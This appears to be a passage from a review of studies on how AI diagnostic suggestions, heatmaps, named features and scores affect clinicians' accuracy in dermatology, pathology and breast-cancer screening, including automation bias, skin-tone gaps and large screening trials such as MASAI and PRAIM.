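*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested AI suggestions without an explanation or a probability. The participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians. The doctors looked at photographs of 46 skin diseases, mostly inflammatory-looking conditions such as eczema and Lyme disease, and typed up to three possible diagnoses. If the AI suggested a different diagnosis, they could make it their first choice, add it to their list or ignore it.

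Working alone from a single photograph, dermatologists listed the correct diagnosis 38% of the time and primary-care physicians 19% of the time. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin than on light skin. The basic AI was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy on every skin tone. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the accuracy of dermatologists' first choices from 27% to 36% and that of primary-care physicians from 13% to 22%.

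However, the suggestions widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five points among primary-care physicians. These physicians gained nine points on average, so they probably still improved on dark skin, but by less than on light skin. The researchers found no clear widening among dermatologists and suggest that generalists may know less about which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin. The AI itself was equally accurate across skin tones, so testing it alone would not have revealed the wider gap.

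Explanations that name visual features would not necessarily close the gap between skin tones. The Lyme disease rash, for example, is usually pink or red on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin. Doctors could check for a feature only if the explanation described how it looks on the patient's skin.

Wrong suggestions did little measurable harm. They lowered first-choice accuracy by 1.2 points in both groups, which was not statistically significant, and doctors replaced a correct first choice with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. But primary-care physicians made few correct diagnoses to begin with. If their starting accuracy on these images was also 13%, a 1.2-point drop would be almost a tenth of their correct diagnoses. When none of their own diagnoses was right, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their first choice 10% of the time, and primary-care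 physicians did so 14% of the time.

The doctors also learned the correct answer after every image, so they could see how reliable the AI was. Doctors in a clinic rarely get feedback this quickly. Groh and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to an artificially improved version of the AI that was right 84% of the time. On images where the two versions made the same suggestion, dermatologists accepted it 47% of the time when it came from the better version and 40% when it came from the basic one.

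The order of the buttons had a larger effect than explanations did in either of Chanda and colleagues' studies. Doctors were nine percentage points less likely to make the AI's suggestion their first choice when the button for doing so was at the bottom of the list instead of the top. With the button at the bottom, the accuracy of doctors' final first choices was 12 points lower for dermatologists and seven points lower for primary-care physicians.

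### Evidence from clinics

*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 studies of patients in clinics. AI performed similarly to dermatologists, detecting 80.9% of melanomas to their 78.6%. Only one study, by Winkler and colleagues, provided usable figures for dermatologists working with AI. Working alone, its 22 dermatologists detected 84.2% of melanomas and correctly cleared 72.1% of other lesions. With AI, these figures rose to 91.9% and 83.7%.

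The AI in that study gave a malignancy score, a type of display that had not helped Tschandl and colleagues' readers. The score may have worked better here because the outcome was melanoma or not, rather than one of seven diagnoses. The AI missed 18.4% of melanomas when used alone. The study's comparison was with unaided dermatologists. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) found that AI outperformed dermatologists at German centres but did not test whether it would change their decisions.

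*The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026) reports that Swedish primary care physicians using a smartphone app detected every invasive melanoma in one study. In an Indian study, a consumer app included the correct diagnosis in its top three 86.1% of the time across 12 groups of skin disease, but its sensitivity for malignant tumours was only 10%. Neither result separates the effect of an explanation from that of the advice.

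Doctors may also respond differently to false alarms and false reassurance. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026) cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a seemingly benign lesion if AI called it malignant, while 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy a suspicious lesion if AI called it benign. If they behave this way, wrong advice will cause more unnecessary biopsies than missed cancers. But reassuring advice can also affect decisions. In a small test by Tschandl and colleagues, doctors used AI to review cases without knowing that these were their own past patients. They switched from removal to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions on benign lesions.

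### Comparing named features with heatmaps

These studies do not show that clinicians catch more errors with checkable features than with heatmaps. Chanda and colleagues compared named features with an unexplained diagnosis, and on their only direct measure of caught errors, clinicians did slightly better with the unexplained diagnosis. The skin-diagnosis experiment that Columbia DBMI described does not show that written reasons help either, because the physicians who resisted wrong advice may have ignored those reasons.

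A better trial would randomly assign clinicians to see the same model's diagnoses alone, with a heatmap, or with named and outlined features. The cases should include some of the model's ordinary errors and some caused by a known shortcut, such as relying on pen marks around suspicious moles. A heatmap might expose that shortcut, while named features might hide it. The trial should include patients with light and dark skin. It should also count both the errors clinicians catch and the correct diagnoses they reject, since they could catch more errors just by distrusting every diagnosis.

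Such a study would also need many cases in which the AI's diagnosis is wrong. Each group would have to make about 380 decisions on wrong advice for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 37% to 47% in the share of errors caught. With ten wrong cases per clinician, that means at least 38 clinicians in each group, and probably more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Researchers should also measure clinicians' skill in advance, since it seems to affect who benefits. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) grouped 41 readers by their scores on introductory images rather than by their self-reported experience.

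## Explanations and confidence cues in pathology

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope or as scanned images on a screen. A scanned slide has far more pixels than a chest X-ray. At 0.25 micrometres per pixel, a common scanning resolution, a piece of tissue 15 mm across produces an image of 60,000 × 60,000 pixels. Inspecting all of it at full magnification would take too long, so pathologists look over the slide at low magnification and zoom in on suspicious areas.

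An AI tool that marks regions of a slide can influence where a pathologist looks, as well as what they conclude. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* describes displays that list the highest-ranked patches of a slide and let the pathologist click through to each one. This saves time if the ranking is good, but a pathologist who examines mainly the listed patches could miss a small tumour elsewhere, which would be an omission error.

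### How slide models work

A whole slide is too large for most networks to process at once, so developers cut it into tiles. Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, used tiles about a quarter of a millimetre wide. The 15 mm piece of tissue would yield about 3,400 of them. A network scores each tile, and the software then combines the scores. The simplest way is to average them:

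**slide score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n**

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, used this method to distinguish two types of liver cancer. It suited their task because the tiles came from areas already known to be tumour. On a whole slide, averaging can hide a small cancer. If 20 of the 3,400 tiles contain cancer and score 0.95, while the rest score 0.02, the slide scores about 0.025, barely higher than the 0.02 of a healthy slide.

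Using the highest tile score avoids this problem but produces many false alarms. If a network wrongly flags one healthy tile in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a healthy slide has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm. Many models therefore learn how much weight to give each tile.

Colouring each tile by its score produces a heatmap with almost no extra work. *Turning the Tide*, a review of AI in liver cancer, describes tools that outline tumours this way. Like a box around a nodule, the heatmap is part of the tool's output. A pathologist can check whether a highlighted tile contains cancer, but the heatmap does not show what in the tile led to the score. A map of the learned weights is harder to interpret, because a tile can get a high weight for lowering the cancer score as well as for raising it.

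### What pathologists prefer to see

In *The Explainability Paradox*, Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022) studied how users interact with several kinds of explanation for digital pathology. According to Manz and colleagues, the study found that pathologists preferred visual explanations because these mirror the way they think.

That familiarity carries a risk. In *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, a review that shares several authors with the Evans study, Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023) warn that an ambiguous explanation can reinforce confirmation bias. A pathologist who already suspects cancer may take a vague patch of colour as support. Plass and colleagues add that different heatmap methods often explain the same image differently, and that most users do not know enough about the methods to judge their limits.

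Manz and colleagues asked 15 pathologists at a German hospital to compare five heatmap methods on prostate biopsies that an AI had graded. The pathologists completed 44 evaluations and ranked Grad-CAM++ first in 66% of them. In 29 evaluations they agreed that the explanations were helpful, and in 27 that they made the AI more trustworthy. However, the researchers had chosen ten slides on which the AI was generally accurate, so more trust was mostly justified, and the study could not test whether a heatmap would reveal a wrong grade.

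One of the study's two Grad-CAM overlays was accidentally inverted, so it highlighted the regions that mattered least to the model, yet Grad-CAM still came second. This is another reason not to treat preference as evidence of faithfulness, although the pathologists may have relied on the other overlay, which was correct and which they usually preferred.

The colours also confused participants. One overlay used red for the areas of highest interest, but pathologists are used to red meaning malignant, and the tool's own map of grades used red for the most aggressive pattern. Participants found it hard to tell the AI's grades from the explanations of those grades.

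### When explanation methods disagree

The heatmap method that best located disease on chest X-rays failed a test of faithfulness, and a similar split appears in pathology. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) compared several methods on small images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. One measure was how well each method's output overlapped with pathologists' outlines of the tumour. With the most accurate of three networks, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.52 out of 1 and ordinary Grad-CAM scored 0.38. SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a model's score among the pixels, scored 0.46.

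The second measure was faithfulness. The software covered up the pixels that each method ranked as most important, a few more at each of 100 steps, and recorded how far the network's probability of cancer fell:

**faithfulness = average over all steps of (original probability − probability after covering)**

SHAP did best, with 0.61. Covering pixels creates images unlike any the network was trained on, which may explain some of the fall.

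Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for busy clinics and SHAP for research that needs maximum faithfulness. But SHAP seems the better choice for clinics that use explanations to catch errors, since faithfulness matters more for that purpose than a good match with the tumour. However, SHAP's maps varied more between similar images and could be harder to interpret.

The labels may explain part of the disagreement. They recorded only whether the central ninth of each image contained cancer. If a tumour filled the whole image, a network could classify it correctly from the centre alone. A perfectly faithful heatmap would then cover only the centre, and its overlap with the pathologist's outline would be 0.11.

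The overlap scores covered only tumour images that the network had classified correctly, as in Saporta and colleagues' chest X-ray study. No pathologist used the heatmaps to make a diagnosis.

### Explanations in pathologists' own terms

Another approach is to build the explanation from features that pathologists already use. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the Gleason system, which now runs from pattern 3, where the tumour still forms recognisable glands, to pattern 5, where it forms almost none. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, trained a network to label each part of an image with a feature such as "poorly formed glands". The software then adds up the probabilities of the features that belong to each pattern:

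**probability of pattern 4 = sum of the probabilities of all pattern 4 features**

The grade therefore depends only on the named features, so the explanation is faithful to this last step. As with the named features for skin lesions, the model could still be using a shortcut to detect a feature.

The project drew on 54 pathologists from ten countries and 1,015 small tissue samples. The network scored 0.713 on a measure of overlap with the pathologists' markings of Gleason patterns, compared with 0.691 for a network trained directly on the patterns. This supports Rudin's view that a more readable model need not be less accurate, even for some images.

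Pathologists often disagreed about the features, however. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement among groups of three pathologists ranged from −0.05 to 0.86 across individual features. The team kept these disagreements in the training data. If two pathologists called an area "poorly formed glands" and the third called it something else, the network learned probabilities of two-thirds and one-third.

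This gives the software a useful measure of uncertainty, but the usual display leaves it out and shows only the most likely feature at each point. The network never ranked some rare features first, including comedonecrosis, an area of dead cells within a tumour that matters for judging a patient's risk. The map would therefore not show comedonecrosis even if the network had given it a substantial probability.

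The display can also contradict the grade. Suppose the network gives a 45% probability to a pattern 3 feature, and 40% and 15% to two pattern 4 features. The map would show the pattern 3 feature, but the software would choose pattern 4 because its two features total 55%.

Mittmann and colleagues tested only whether the network agreed with annotations, not whether it changed pathologists' decisions. They cite evidence that this kind of explanation increases confidence and trust. But when Chanda and colleagues tested explanations that named features of skin lesions, trust rose without any sign that clinicians caught more of the AI's errors.

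### Wrong advice about liver cancer

Kiani and colleagues tested pathologists' decisions by having eleven of them classify 80 slides as hepatocellular carcinoma or cholangiocarcinoma, the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The distinction affects treatment because a liver transplant is a widely accepted option for hepatocellular carcinoma but often unsuitable for cholangiocarcinoma.

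Each pathologist read every slide once with the AI and once without it, at least two weeks apart. When using the AI, they chose which area of tumour it would analyse and uploaded that area. The screen then showed a probability for each diagnosis and a heatmap.

Accuracy was 89.8% without the AI and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was significant among nine of the pathologists, but this analysis left out two who did not fit the study's experience categories and whose accuracy had fallen from 96.9% to 93.1%.

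The small average change combined two large, opposite effects. Correct advice from the model multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3, while wrong advice cut them to a quarter of their unaided level. A pathologist who is right 90% of the time alone would therefore be right about 97% of the time with correct advice and about 70% of the time with wrong advice. Both effects appeared at every level of experience and on easy and difficult cases.

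The model alone was right 84.2% of the time, less often than the pathologists working alone. The pathologists evidently followed it too often when it was wrong, even though they could see its probabilities and heatmaps. Every assisted reading included both, so the study cannot show whether either reduced or increased the harm from the model's errors.

### Estimating tumour cells against the clock

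Some genetic tests work only if enough of the cells in a sample come from the tumour. Pathologists usually estimate the percentage by eye. If they overestimate it, the laboratory may run a test on too little tumour DNA, miss a mutation and lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained pathology staff to make such estimates for 20 images. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They had ten seconds per image for half the images in each round.

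The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The researchers then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases but abandoned a correct answer in 38, so following the AI did slightly more harm than good by this measure.

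The study's reported automation bias rate of 7% is based on the 38 harmful changes. It is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so people must have followed a higher share of the AI's errors. But some changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since these estimates vary a good deal. No group repeated the task without AI to show how often people cross the 25% line by chance.

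Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, with 19 in each condition. But the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the time limit and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the AI across all the images:

**reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)**

Someone who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5. The average score rose significantly under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55. However, the formula ignores direction, so the same person would still score 0.25 if they moved away from the AI estimate to 30%.

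*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same experiment with a method that accounts for direction. The AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the person's own first estimate. The paper calls this anchoring, where a number pulls later judgements towards it. Giving independent advice half the weight is generally reasonable, as the paper also notes, but it is dangerous to give a bad estimate as much weight as a good one.

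More experienced participants relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Higher confidence while using the AI was associated with greater reliance on it, so a pathologist's confidence would be a poor guide to whether the advice was wrong.

The experiment did not compare ways of presenting the estimate. For a related task, counting cells that carry a marker of tumour growth, Plass and colleagues recommend that software mark every cell it has counted and let the pathologist click on mistakes. This could make errors easier to find, since the pathologist could check a small area and judge whether the total was plausible.

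### Setting uncertain cases aside

In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) applied uncertainty methods to distinguishing two types of lung cancer. Their method estimates uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, according to *Uncertainty-aware deep-learning model for prediction of supratentorial hematoma expansion*.

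An uncertainty threshold is harder to apply to a whole slide, because the software has to combine the uncertainty of thousands of tiles. If it averages the tiles' values, a few uncertain tiles at the edge of a small tumour will hardly affect the result, and the threshold could let through a case that a pathologist should examine.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied conformal prediction to prostate biopsies. Doctors often take about 12 samples from one man, so it matters whether the error rate is measured per sample or per patient. If each sample's list of diagnoses has a 95% chance of containing the right one, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 lists do is only 54%.

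A hospital judging a referral method needs to know how many cases the method sets aside and how often the AI is wrong about the rest. The blood-cell study by Mehmood and colleagues allows a rough estimate of both. Their model sorted images of single cells, not whole slides, into nine types. It correctly classified about 99% of 3,205 images from 16 patients.

With a conformal target of 90%, the model's lists contained the correct cell type for 89.7% of images, which is lower than the model's accuracy. Conformal methods normally add answers to a list starting with the most probable, so a list that leaves out the model's first choice must be empty. At least 9% of the images must therefore have had empty lists, which a laboratory could treat as referrals. The minimum is 5% with a target of 95% and 19% with a target of 80%.

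The model made only about 32 errors in total, so the error rate among the remaining images could not have been much above 1%. But referral would have been inefficient, because at the 90% target the model's first choice was correct for at least nine in ten of the images with empty lists. Staff would have spent most of their time rechecking correct answers.

The model was less accurate on 2,000 images from another collection, classifying 94% of them correctly into five broader categories. The conformal threshold was also based on images from only about six patients, too few to represent the variety a laboratory would see. No pathologist used the lists, so the study did not test whether an empty list would prompt a closer look at the cell.

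## AI malignancy scores shown to readers of screening mammograms

Breast screening has tested referral on a much larger scale than pathology has, because some programmes now use an AI score to decide how many radiologists read a woman's mammogram. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and the woman is recalled for more tests if a suspicious finding is upheld, but they still miss cancers. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reports that the Dutch programme found 6,303 cancers among 874,391 women in 2024, and that about 2,200 women a year are diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of a clear result. Radiologists who look back at the earlier mammograms can see signs of between 17% and 58% of these "interval cancers".

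AI tools for screening usually show a score and mark suspicious regions, but they seldom give a reason for either.

### How a score decides who reads the mammogram

A screening examination normally consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how a commercial German product, Vara MG, scores them. Neural networks score each image, along with any earlier mammograms of the same woman, and a further model combines the scores into one number between 0 and 1. The developers used past German screening data to choose two thresholds, aiming to put about 60% of examinations below the lower one and 1.5% above the upper one. The software tags the first group "normal" and treats the second as highly suspicious. The rest get no label, so radiologists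 read them without advice.

Other products display the score itself. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* shows a screen with a risk category for the whole examination and a score beside each suspicious region. Scores of 80 or higher appear in red. Circles mark soft-tissue lesions, and diamonds mark calcifications (small calcium deposits). The shapes indicate what kind of finding to look for, but not why the software marked it as suspicious.

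In the large Swedish screening trial, known as MASAI, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. If a share *d* of examinations goes to two readers and the rest to one, the saving compared with double reading is:

**saving = (1 − d) ÷ 2**

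The MASAI trial cut screen reading by 44% compared with having two readers for every examination, so about 12% of examinations must still have had two readers. The reduction cannot exceed half unless some examinations have no human reader.

An AI score can also add a step to the reading process. In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI result. Cases with a score of 10 then went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the AI result.

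Thresholds may need adjusting in a new setting. When researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 British screening sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new data differed from the old, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that a score can mislead readers. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

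| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, scoring 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

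RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* shows that the screen included a heatmap readers could turn off. The heatmap did not prevent the errors, but without a comparison display, the experiment could not determine whether it made them more or less common. Dratsch suggested showing the system's confidence, teaching users how it reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment did not test any of these.

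The gaps of 37 to 60 points between the two columns overstate the harm from wrong advice. Nobody read the mammograms without AI, so part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping the readers. A wrong category also does not always change the woman's care. Categories 1 and 2, for example, both mean she needs no further tests.

The tool's 30% error rate in the main set lowered inexperienced readers' average accuracy. They got about 62% of those 40 mammograms right. If the tool had been wrong only 5% of the time and they had responded in the same way, they would have got about 77% right, but each wrong suggestion would have been just as likely to mislead them. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged readers to check the tool less.

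Radiologists also read mammograms differently in an experiment than in routine screening. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Readers without AI detected 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% for the radiologists who originally read the same mammograms in routine screening, but they also wrongly suspected cancer in many more healthy women. With a commercial AI tool, the readers in the experiment detected only 75% of the cancers but correctly cleared 86% of healthy women, up from 67% without it. The tool's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and seems to have made the readers more cautious about recalling women.

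Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. That seems fair for the size of the effect Dratsch and colleagues measured, but a later experiment with a real tool also found a large effect.

### Cancers that a real tool missed

In that experiment, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the set included 14 cancers the tool had missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Because the tool really made these errors, the result is stronger evidence than one from an experiment that shows readers an invented wrong category. Bernstein and colleagues found a similar effect when their simulated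 AI labelled chest films with cancer "Normal".

On 14 mammograms from healthy women that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. One example suggests that low scores may have reassured readers even when they came with marks. Without AI, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on a healthy woman's mammogram. With AI, only two marked anything, although the tool had marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The researchers concluded that developers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They also warned against adding marks, because the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

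Eye tracking showed that readers paid slightly less visual attention to the missed cancers when they used AI. Their eyes stopped 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, and each stop was a little shorter with AI. These differences are much smaller than the drop in detection, so readers may have looked at some cancers and then taken the lack of a warning from the tool as a sign that they were harmless.

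A larger eye-tracking study had more favourable results. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tested 12 screening radiologists on 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI, the AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and readers spent longer looking at the cancers (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is true when the tool has marked the cancer, but a narrower search could lead to an omission error when the tool has missed it.

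### MASAI's interval cancers

If such errors were common enough to outweigh the benefits, AI should increase the number of interval cancers. To check this, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the software determined the number of readers and, as The ASCO Post reports, highlighted suspicious findings.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Double reading without AI |
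|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalls (interim analysis of 80,033 women) | 22 | 20 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%" overstates this result, because the true effect could be an increase of up to 18%. There were fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89), but the researchers present this comparison as descriptive only.

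The trial also calculated sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found:

**sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)**

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Some of this increase could come from overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Such cancers add to the number found at screening without reducing the number of interval cancers. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. However, sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers considered separately, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

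### PRAIM's "normal" tags and safety net

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was much larger but not randomised. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read mammograms from 461,818 women and chose, for each examination, whether to use Vara's software. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used the software.

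Radiologists chose which software to use for each examination. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious cases. This left fewer likely cancers in the AI group. The raw cancer detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. After the researchers adjusted for the readers and the AI's prediction, the rates were 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was almost the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

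The result therefore depends heavily on the adjustment, although it held up under several alternative methods. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never become dangerous. The rate of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance.

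PRAIM also shows how readers responded to individual pieces of advice. Its "safety net" appeared only after a radiologist had judged as clear an examination that the software had classified as highly suspicious. The software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

| Safety net in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software considered the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
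| Radiologist had judged it clear and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than half, so they were not simply following the software. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer, and Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to find out. They also write that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise", which may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have detected the cancer.

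By contrast, radiologists could see the "normal" tags in the list before opening an examination. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. The published counts allow a rough check on whether the tags made them less watchful. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, where they could not see the tags, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, 16 more than they did. The shortfall could be due to chance or to differences between the groups. Radiologists with AI also recalled slightly more of the tagged women (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), which does not suggest that they had stopped looking. Even if the tags did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, that is far fewer than the 204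 found through the safety net.

### How averages improve despite misleading advice

A tool can mislead radiologists badly on the cancers it misses and still increase the total number they find, because it misses few cancers. In a single-reader study described by AuntMinnie, the tool missed 15 of 171 cancers, or about 9%. If readers' detection of those cancers fell by 32 points, as in Chen's experiment, a gain of only about three points on the other 91% would offset the loss. Any larger gain would produce a favourable trial result, even though radiologists would miss some women's cancers that they would have found without the tool.

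The gain is not guaranteed. In the single-reader study, cancer detection and the other screening measures did not change significantly after AI was introduced.

If a woman in MASAI's AI group later developed an interval cancer, the trial cannot show whether a radiologist would have seen it without the score, or whether a second reader would have caught it. Comparing mammograms with similar scores, some read by radiologists who could see the score and some by radiologists who could not, would more directly measure the effect of displaying the score.

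Radiologists can also miss cancers by rejecting correct AI advice. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the AI recommended recalling some women whose cancers were detected only later, but human arbitrators overruled it. In around half of these cases, the AI had marked the right place. The researchers suggest showing the type of lesion, a confidence value for each region and more explanation. These cases are probably the best argument for adding explanations to a screening display, but the study did not test whether explanations would have changed the arbitrators' decisions.

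### Automating only the confident cases

One way to avoid misleading radiologists is to let the software decide the clearest cases and give no advice on the others. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, using records from the German programme. They set a lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and an upper threshold so that 98% of healthy women scored below it. The AI decided cases that scored outside the two thresholds, and the original radiologist's decision stood for those in between.

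Their main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had not supplied any training data.

| | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI on confident cases, radiologist on the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist overall but more accurate on the cases where it was confident. Leaving those cases to the AI and the rest to a radiologist therefore worked better than using either alone. The AI correctly cleared 63% of examinations, which radiologists would not have needed to read.

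The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision, but PRAIM's radiologists later rejected more than half of the alerts they saw. The test data included only cancers that double reading had found, so the study did not count cancers that both radiologists and the AI would have missed. Leibig and several colleagues worked for Vara, which funded the study and makes the software used in PRAIM.

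PRAIM's researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". Reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a similar simulation in Norway, which cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

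In a Dutch study, AI decided alone only when it was confident, and radiologists read the remaining examinations. This reduced radiologists' work by 38% without changing recall or detection rates. But Sarah Verboom, who led the study, said that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*).

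### Adding detail to the display

Showing more information on the screen does not necessarily help. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested four displays on 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists. Ud Din and colleagues counted this breast cancer study as a negative result for explanations. The clinicians classified ultrasound images, not mammograms, as healthy, benign or malignant. They first read ten images without AI, then ten with each display, always in the same order.

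| Display | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI diagnosis only | 73.6% |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 74.1% |
| Diagnosis, probabilities and tumour location | 66.3% |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked | 66.8% |

Clinicians were more accurate with any of the displays than without AI, but adding the tumour's location lowered accuracy by about seven points. They also found the most detailed display harder to understand and took longer to decide with it, so it may have overloaded them. However, the drop amounts to less than one image per clinician. Clinicians had read 30 images before they saw the location, so fatigue could explain the drop, as could slightly harder images or one more AI error in the later sets. The result is a good reason to test detailed displays before using them, although it is weak evidence that location marks do harm.

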